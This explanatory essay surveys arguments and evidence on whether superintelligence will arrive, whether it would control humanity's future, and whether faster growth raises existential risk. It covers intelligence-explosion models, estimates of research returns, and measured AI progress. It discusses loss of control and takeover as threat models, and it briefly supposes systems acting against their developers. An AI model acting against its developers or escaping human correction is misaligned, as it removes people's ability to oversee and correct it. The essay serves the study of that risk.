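# Whether superintelligence will arise and decide humanity's future, and whether faster technological growth raises existential risk

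## The two questions and the terms they need

Superintelligence is a hypothetical machine system that far exceeds the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. People have speculated about such machines since the early days of computing, and much of that writing concerns the worry that such a system might end up deciding what happens to people. A broader worry concerns technology in general. Nuclear weapons gave a few governments the means to destroy most large cities, and some later invention might do worse, perhaps before anyone understands what it can do.

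These worries raise two questions. How likely is it that people will build superintelligence and that it will then determine humanity's future? And does faster technological progress raise the chance of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, especially while people understand the new technology poorly?

A confident answer to either question would leave the other open. Superintelligence could arrive slowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), that it may come through a long series of advances and deployments that spread through the economy, with no single moment of launch. Machines could come to run the world this way over many decades of ordinary growth.

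Fast progress could also be deadly without superintelligence. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026), the text of a talk by the physicist Michael Nielsen, describes this danger growing in stages. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not end the species. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten its existence, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, on Nielsen's account, bioengineering meant that much smaller groups could plausibly cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

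The two questions overlap. Nielsen expects superintelligence to speed up discovery in general, and so to reveal unknown dangers ten or a hundred times faster than people have. Nielsen treats loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or overrule the AI systems that shape their future, as a special case of that larger problem. On the other side, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that shared human aims could help prevent wars and counter new weapons, so a world that gave it up would keep all its other risks.

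### Superintelligence and AGI

The idea is about as old as the computer. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments, Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and at some stage "take control". The mathematician Irving John Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

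Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good inferred that the machine would design better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The phrase now means runaway progress in which AI builds better AI, which then does the next round of AI research. Good called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often drop that proviso. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* also includes his forecast that it was more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the missed date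 does not affect his argument that such a machine would design better ones.

Good's definition requires the machine to beat everyone at everything. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses a slightly looser definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nielsen's definition covers a system that can rapidly learn to do far better than an intelligent person at nearly all intellectual tasks, excluding those where people are already near the ceiling (such as noughts and crosses) or where "better" has no clear meaning. Under this definition, a machine could qualify before it had mastered any particular profession.

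Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower milestone than superintelligence and means AI that can do about everything a person can do intellectually. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest of forecasts by the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, equates AGI with the point at which AI could fully automate remote jobs. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, prefer the term "transformative AI", which in its mature form outperforms people in all economically valuable tasks and automates labour completely. A system that could do every remote job but no plumbing would meet Aschenbrenner's standard but not theirs. These differences matter when comparing forecasts, because two forecasters with identical expectations can give dates years apart if they use different definitions. Bostrom declines to define either AGI or superintelligence precisely, on the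 ground that his argument about timing doesn't depend on it.

### Existential risk

The term "existential risk" comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom formally defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

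The definition excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom also excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. The definition does cover some outcomes short of extinction, such as people living on indefinitely in a condition that rules out any further development.

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom ranked possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which people might be living. Engineered pathogens came fifth, and "something unforeseen" was a little further down the list.

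The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" in the definition could include machines, so a future with flourishing machines and no people might not count as a catastrophe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) avoid this problem by referring to human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Their human-centred definition suits the question of superintelligence better, because the worry there is that machines might do well while people do badly.

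### Probabilities for events that have never happened

A probability for the extinction of a technological civilisation or the arrival of superintelligence has to be a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number, because nobody can count cases of either the way an insurer counts house fires. Philosophers commonly model opinion this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains, and model learning as updating these numbers. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in an event considers it about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten.

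Bostrom used the first atomic test to show why that is enough for a risk to be real. Before the test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but the test still carried an existential risk given what people knew at the time, which was all they had to base their decision on.

Two well-informed people can therefore hold different credences without either making an arithmetic mistake, and a single outcome rarely proves a credence wrong. The usual check is to collect many forecasts and see whether events given a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. This check cannot be done for human extinction, because no one would survive to do it. At best, researchers can test the same forecasters on smaller questions that resolve sooner.

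Some critics reject the numbers for this reason. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe them as speculation dressed up by "pseudo-quantification". Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes the milder view that experts' guesses may be the best available with so little empirical evidence, but that analysts have other tools for handling uncertainty and should use them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, point out that however well analysts guess, they can assign probabilities only to scenarios someone has thought of, and that people tend to infer future dangers from past ones.

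These objections are strong against reading "10 percent" as a measurement, but weaker against using numbers to keep one's reasoning consistent. If someone puts the chance of superintelligence this century at 20 percent and the chance that superintelligence arises and causes a catastrophe this century at 30 percent, the figures contradict each other, because the second event can't happen without the first. The contradiction would be hard to see if the estimates were "fairly unlikely" and "quite possible."

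### A chain of three probabilities

The question of superintelligence becomes easier to handle in pieces. One needs the chance that people build superintelligence by some date, the chance that it controls the future if they build it, and the chance that its control is catastrophic if it has it. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier events have happened, and so the three multiply. With purely illustrative values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4:

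0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16

The same three numbers fix the chances of the other outcomes.

| Outcome (illustrative numbers) | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence by the date | 1 − 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Superintelligence, but it does not control the future | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Machine control without catastrophe | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Machine control with catastrophe | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.16 |

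Machines control the future in 40 percent of cases here, and more than half of those cases do not end in catastrophe. Control and catastrophe are different outcomes, so establishing one does not establish the other. Machines might govern in a way that leaves people safe and prosperous, though without self-rule. Freitas Groff (2023) found a similar gap in a rough exercise using reference classes, which are sets of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a similar new case. Depending on the class, the estimate for AGI's control over resources that humans now hold ranged from 5 to 60 percent, with averages of about 16 to 26 percent. The estimated odds of human extinction were far lower.

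The product is also very sensitive to its inputs. If reasonable people could put the three values as low as 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, or as high as 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7, the product ranges from 1 percent to 53 percent. The chain also covers only one route to disaster. In the 40 percent of cases where superintelligence exists but does not rule, people could still use it to design a weapon that kills everyone, so 0.16 is not the whole risk from the technology.

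### Risk that builds up over time

The question of whether faster growth raises existential risk requires a measure of risk over time, called the hazard rate. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, defines it as the probability per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The condition matters because an existential catastrophe can happen only once.

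The cumulative risk over a period is the sum of the hazard rate over that period, and the probability of survival is e^(−cumulative risk). If the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, the cumulative risk is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The chance of survival is then e^(−0.12), or about 0.887, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if the world survived the earlier ones.

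Ten years at the same rate give a cumulative risk of 1.2 (a sum, so it can exceed one) and a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. If the rate never fell, catastrophe would eventually be certain. But if it halved every year, the cumulative risk would never pass 0.24, and humanity would have a 79 percent chance of surviving for good. Long-run survival therefore requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough to keep the cumulative risk finite.

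Natural hazards account for very little of the total existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on the record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species, that the natural risk is below one in 870,000 per year, or roughly a hundredth of a percent per century. If the present risk is much higher, most of it comes from human activity.

State risk accrues for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, while transition risk comes from developing or introducing something new. Bostrom, who popularised the distinction in 2014, called transition risk "step risk". The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* illustrates state risk with the standard example of an asteroid. Without any defence, an impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because the Earth has been exposed for another year. Stocks of nuclear weapons also create state risk. The first atomic test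 is an example of transition risk, because the feared ignition of the atmosphere would have come from the explosion itself, regardless of whether the test took place in 1945 or 1955.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of superintelligence as a transition risk of this kind. The risk spikes, and then the total risk probably stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the superintelligence can prevent any others. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a heart patient deciding whether to have surgery. The disease carries a small daily risk that adds up, while the operation carries a large risk all at once. Advanced AI may carry both kinds of risk, as it does in Gan's model. Training a stronger system is dangerous at any pace, and each month a system is in use, people have new chances to misuse it and it has new chances to act against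 its developers.

Acceleration means faster movement along a path of technological development. It is balanced if dangerous and protective technologies speed up equally. If a dangerous stage carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each month, getting through it in one year instead of two cuts the total chance from about 21 percent to 11. A one-off transition risk of 10 percent stays at 10 percent if acceleration changes only its date, though it could well rise if haste leaves less time for precautions. Stagnation, a permanent halt at the present level of technology, avoids future transitions, but today's state risks continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive formal conditions under which acceleration lowers total risk.

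### What each kind of evidence could settle

Theoretical arguments could show that superintelligence is possible, or that some obstacle rules it out, but they can hardly show when to expect it. Measured trends in AI can support a date, provided the trends continue and they measure what matters. Experts can judge every part of the chain, including the parts with no data, and their judgement deserves about as much trust as their record on resolved questions warrants. Argument and experiment can both help answer whether machines would control the future. Researchers can test how far present systems accept correction, though a later and much stronger system might behave differently.

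On whether faster growth raises existential risk, history can show how often inventors missed a danger and how long it took to discover. The historical record cannot include an existential catastrophe, because people survived to write it. Formal models can show which assumptions make faster progress safer and which make it more dangerous, but their hazard rates are inputs that have to come from other sources.

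## Theoretical arguments about whether superintelligence can be built

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would design still better machines and so set off an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) split this argument into premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where the argument goes wrong.

Chalmers works with three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the cleverest person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

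1. People will build AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

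### The premises and the objections to each

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with an argument from brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to physical laws. He also argues that people will eventually be able to simulate such a machine closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original.

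The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block objected that a simulation might behave just like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computer can emulate human thought. Even if he is right, engineers might build a machine that uses whatever non-computational process the brain uses. A strong dualism, in which something nonphysical steers the brain and nobody can reproduce it, would defeat the premise. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this one.

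Another argument for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Bostrom and Carl Shulman pointed out that human existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because only creatures whose ancestors evolved intelligence can ask the question, however rarely that happens in the universe. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers reduces the evolutionary argument to a secondary role.

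The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, and neither is brain emulation, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. Machine learning is extendible, since engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. A critic who rejects the premise has to hold either that people are already near the maximum possible intelligence, or that human engineers happen to be able to build systems up to the human level but no further, and Chalmers finds neither very plausible.

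Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. Chalmers supports it with the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can build a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, 49 generations give a hundredfold increase. But if the gain halves with each generation, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point.

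Chalmers gives only weak evidence that gains in intelligence will keep producing proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He suggests that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. He concedes that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this type, and in his reply to commentators he regrets that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis.

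The reply also reports a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. If a "superteacher" could teach people to be better teachers than any before, those teachers would train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, presumably because the capacity of pupils' brains limits what better teaching can do. Someone who accepts Good's argument therefore needs a reason to think designing AI differs from teaching in this respect.

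Some critics deny that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers answers that the argument for an intelligence explosion works for any ability that improves itself, such as programming. An explosion in programming ability would matter to everyone else only if it also brought other abilities, such as skill in science or war, and he leaves open how far it would. He guesses that the most likely obstacle is motivation, because people or the machines themselves might decide not to build the next system.

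### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) defines the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate, until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control human destiny. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the third premise, particularly the speed and duration of growth it requires.

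This is a very demanding claim. Something that doubles every two years takes about twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In the model from Bostrom's 2014 book, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks claims of such growth deserve low credence without strong evidence, because rapid growth seldom lasts. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026.

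Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and for less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry used more labour and money, while research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad compares research to fishing a pond in which the easy fish are caught first. Replacing human researchers with machines would not make the remaining ideas easier to find.

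Even if ideas keep coming, a single slow step can limit the speed of the whole process. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the remaining tenth does not speed up at all, the whole runs only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can quickly make thousands of times more efficient. Transistors are also approaching the size of atoms.

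His last general argument is that extra computing power brings diminishing returns. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in performance. The best circuits held 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

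Thorstad argues that Chalmers's Turing example comes from one moment at the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that gains stay proportionate over many generations. Thorstad adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

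In Bostrom's model, a system's rate of improvement equals the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He defends this by supposing that systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, but the chip figures show that the effort was far from constant.

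These criticisms substantially weaken Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments for an intelligence explosion. They give less reason to think that one won't happen, and defenders have several replies.

One response is to defend a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis. *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper co-written by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, separates a weak version from a strong one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. Growth also doesn't have to continue forever. Chalmers's argument needs only enough generations of AI to reach superintelligence, and a process that grows explosively for a while and then levels off could still produce systems far more intelligent than people.

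The evidence on performance also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had already noted that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it does not. The useful question is therefore what machines could do.

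Diminishing returns pose a harder question. In Thorstad's examples, such as drug discovery, research became more difficult, but its products could not do research themselves. If AI does AI research, each improvement also increases the research effort. Whether progress speeds up then depends on whether effort or difficulty grows faster.

### The growth-theory version

Economists usually describe this contest with a number, r, which is how many times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as good. The value of r matters because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a feedback loop does not by itself determine how fast anything grows.

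"Capability" here usually means efficiency, or how little computing power a system needs to reach a given standard. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort arrives twice as fast. Meanwhile, the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one. Dividing the work by the speed shows how long each doubling takes compared with the one before:

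2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.2 this is 0.89, so each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last. The times form a shrinking series with a finite sum, 1 ÷ (1 − 0.89), or about 9 times the length of the first doubling. At r = 0.8 the ratio is 1.19 and progress keeps slowing. At exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the first doubling takes a year, the totals are:

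| r | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about 1,000,000-fold) | Endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.3 years | 8.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.0 | 10 years | 20 years | never complete |
| 0.8 | 25 years | 164 years | never complete |

The calculation assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much work. If they partly duplicate one another's work, the ratios move closer to 1, but the dividing line stays at r = 1. In the comments on *Rebooting the singularity*, one critic doubted that a thousand copies of the same AI would behave like a thousand researchers, because they would share the same blind spots. The post's author replied that hiring also has diminishing returns, because a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates.

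Nobody expects capability to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) treats the infinite result as a sign that something left out of the model must take over first, probably the time each round of the loop takes. A new system must be trained and tested before it can help build the next, but in the example with r = 1.2, the fortieth doubling would last only about four days. Ord shows that capability can become infinite in finite time only if the time per round shrinks towards zero. If each round has a minimum length, progress could still be faster than exponential, but capability would always remain finite.

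Ord also shows that the usual equation leaves out some intermediate cases. In that equation, the rate at which capability increases is a power of its current level, so any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date. Slightly different equations give growth that is faster than any exponential but finite at every date.

Ord also objects that these models describe more and more AI researchers of the same quality, which is an efficiency explosion, whereas Chalmers and Good had machines of rising intelligence in mind. He regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, but nobody has yet properly modelled this.

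### Estimates of r

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* surveys ways to estimate these returns in various fields of software, including computer chess, and notes that frequent measurements of progress are rare.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) think the evidence favours an explosion. They conclude that once AI automates AI research, the resulting feedback could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly.

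Ho and Whitfill are more doubtful in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025). They first measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r exceeded 1 in all three fields and were highest for language models. But the uncertainty was large, and estimates across the fields fell on both sides of 1.

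They then tried a measure based on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training roughly tripled each year. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. With computing power weighted two-thirds and staff one-third, research inputs grew at about 1.15, so r is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or roughly 0.96.

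The data are too poor for a figure that close to 1 to settle much. Language-model researchers borrow ideas from computer vision, and companies borrow from universities, so both measures miss some of the effort behind the progress. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so including it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise r. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of progress and had to assume that it was constant.

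Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much a one-point gain in AI capability increases the productivity of AI research. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In their model, if the increase is at least 15 percent, progress accelerates even when staff and computing power stay fixed. Their rough estimate, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, is about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback from AI to AI research is too weak to sustain an acceleration at present, but that it has been strengthening and could cross the threshold in the near future. Their estimate is more informative than the historical estimates of r because it uses evidence of AI helping with the research, although it relies heavily on reports that may be wrong.

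### How tightly computing power and other inputs bind

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use computing power. If AI supplies a million new researchers while the number of chips stays the same, many of those researchers may have to wait to run experiments. People disagree about the extent to which better thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

Ho and Whitfill consider two possibilities. If sustained progress requires growth in both thinking and computing power for experiments, research eventually advances only as fast as the supply of computing power grows, and no value of r produces an explosion. Under a milder assumption, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, extra thinking always helps, but a fixed supply of chips reduces the effective returns by two-thirds. This lowers the company-based estimate of r from 0.96 to about 0.3 and also brings the estimates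 from paper counts below 1.

On the other side, Eth and Davidson argue that software progress could accelerate even with fixed hardware. More efficient algorithms reduce the computation that each experiment and training run needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers might also choose their experiments more carefully. The ratio of researchers to computing power has already changed by orders of magnitude without halting progress, which counts against the harsher assumption that a shortage of either would halt it.

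The reply that experiments will need less computing power is weaker if informative experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest models in use. A fixed stock of chips allows only a limited number of experiments of that size, however efficient the software becomes. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress, or by checking whether algorithms that work in small models also work in large ones. The second test is expensive with frontier models, so few organisations could run it.

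Other inputs could run short too. AI might do most of a research job but lack the judgement to choose good problems, so human researchers would limit the pace of research. High-quality training data might also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies on both sides, including one concluding that most algorithmic progress lets models learn as much from less data. Ho and Whitfill would think a software-driven intelligence explosion less likely if most past gains came from better data.

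Cunningham and colleagues add a problem similar to Chalmers's doubt about programming ability. AI might rapidly become better at improving algorithms while progressing much more slowly at the broader tasks that matter to the economy. Such a narrow explosion could happen inside a few companies without producing superintelligence in the sense of AI that outperforms humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

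### Explosive growth through the wider economy

The shortage of chips is a strong objection to an explosion from software alone, but it is weaker over longer periods because an economy can build more chips. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine a slower loop, in which AI workers produce goods and the proceeds pay for more machines and more AI workers. They define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30 percent above its previous peak within a year, about ten times the usual growth rate.

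Their main argument comes from the same family of models as r. For the American economy as a whole, research returns are about 0.32, far below 1. But if AI can replace human labour, output can also grow through investment in machines. Growth becomes explosive if the returns to research and the returns to investment add up to more than 1, so the returns to investment need only exceed about 0.68. This means that a 10 percent increase in machines and AI workers would have to raise output by more than about 6.8 percent. Economists often assume that output would rise by the full 10 percent, because a second identical factory should produce as much as the first.

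They also show that growth could be explosive without technological progress. Using an estimate of the brain's computing power and hardware prices at the time, they put the cost of the hardware for one AI worker at about $15,000. If each AI worker were as productive as an average American worker, an economy that invested a fifth of its output, a normal saving rate in Western countries, would grow by more than 30 percent a year. They assume, however, that the software would be as efficient as the brain.

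Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections, including regulation, consumers' preference for goods made by people, and shortages of inputs such as land and energy. They find that many of the objections lack numbers. Critics say, for example, that a scarce input will limit growth, but don't show that the limit is below 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation seriously but doubt that governments could coordinate restrictions for long. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against much confidence in that figure because it relies on economic models applied far outside the conditions in which they were tested.

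One can accept this argument without accepting Good's. According to the description of a later interview with the two, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they find an intelligence explosion implausible but still expect the economy to double every year or two. They think AI would transform the world through a vast build-up of machines and workers, and that the physical economy would cause much of the delay.

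### How far theory can fix a probability

There are good theoretical reasons to think superintelligence is possible. Human brains show that physical systems can reach human-level intelligence, and no argument in this debate gives a convincing reason why that level should be the limit. This supports a high credence that someone could eventually build superintelligence, but it is almost no evidence about which decade or century that might happen in.

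The chance of an explosion is much less certain, because it depends on the choice of model as well as on data. If someone thinks r is most likely around 1.2 and is 90 percent sure that it lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with uncertainty that is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the chance that r exceeds 1 is about 61 percent. If fixed computing power then cuts the effective returns to a third, r has to exceed 3, and the chance falls to about 9 percent. Both estimates use the same data and differ only because of an assumption about experiments that nobody has tested properly.

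A low r makes a sudden leap unlikely, but superintelligence could still arrive more slowly, so neither figure is the probability of superintelligence. If r is 0.8, for example, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, but capability keeps doubling, and people can also add chips and researchers.

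## Measured trends in AI progress and forecasts built on them

Theory is little help in predicting when superintelligence might arrive, so forecasters mostly estimate the date by extrapolating from measurements of what AI systems can do. By late 2026, they could use several broad measures of capability and one unusually close look inside an AI company.

### What the main measures capture

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because early models fail almost every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by placing easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale, which is possible when models have taken overlapping sets of tests. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high. The best score had been rising by about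 14 points a year since September 2024.

A point on this scale has no everyday meaning, so an employer cannot tell from a score of 174 which jobs the model can do. The index also covers only abilities that have benchmarks, and most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks that human experts have also done and measures each task's length by how long the experts took. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon on software tasks of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. From 2019 through 2025, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, so they grew not quite fourfold annually. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows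 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would mean eightfold growth a year.

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's test suite contained few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had guessed how long a person would need. Once a model passes nearly every task in a suite, the results put a lower limit on its ability but provide little evidence of how much better it might be.

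Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite would have a horizon of about 240 hours on the easily checked tasks and four to six hours on the companies' internal tasks.

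METR revised its tests in November 2026 to include much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

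The way companies train models probably explains part of this gap. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to use on tasks where success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm. Choosing a new research direction is one such task, and an AI would have to do it well to replace human AI researchers.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often judges rate the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. From the best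 agent of October 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2, the odds of success rose 27-fold in 13 months, from about 1:39 to about 7:10.

A freelance project comes with a brief and ends with a finished product, whereas much other work consists of deciding what needs doing, persuading colleagues and dealing with the consequences for years afterwards. A client who cannot tell in advance which projects will fail also still has to check all of them, so a success rate of 41 percent does not mean that AI could replace 41 percent of freelancers.

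These measures track how capable AI is. They do not show whether AI is speeding up its own development, which the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure acceleration in AI R&D. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company, ending on 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

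*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access unprecedented. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion.) The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of how a future model would perform. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR still could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or the unreleased models.

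The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

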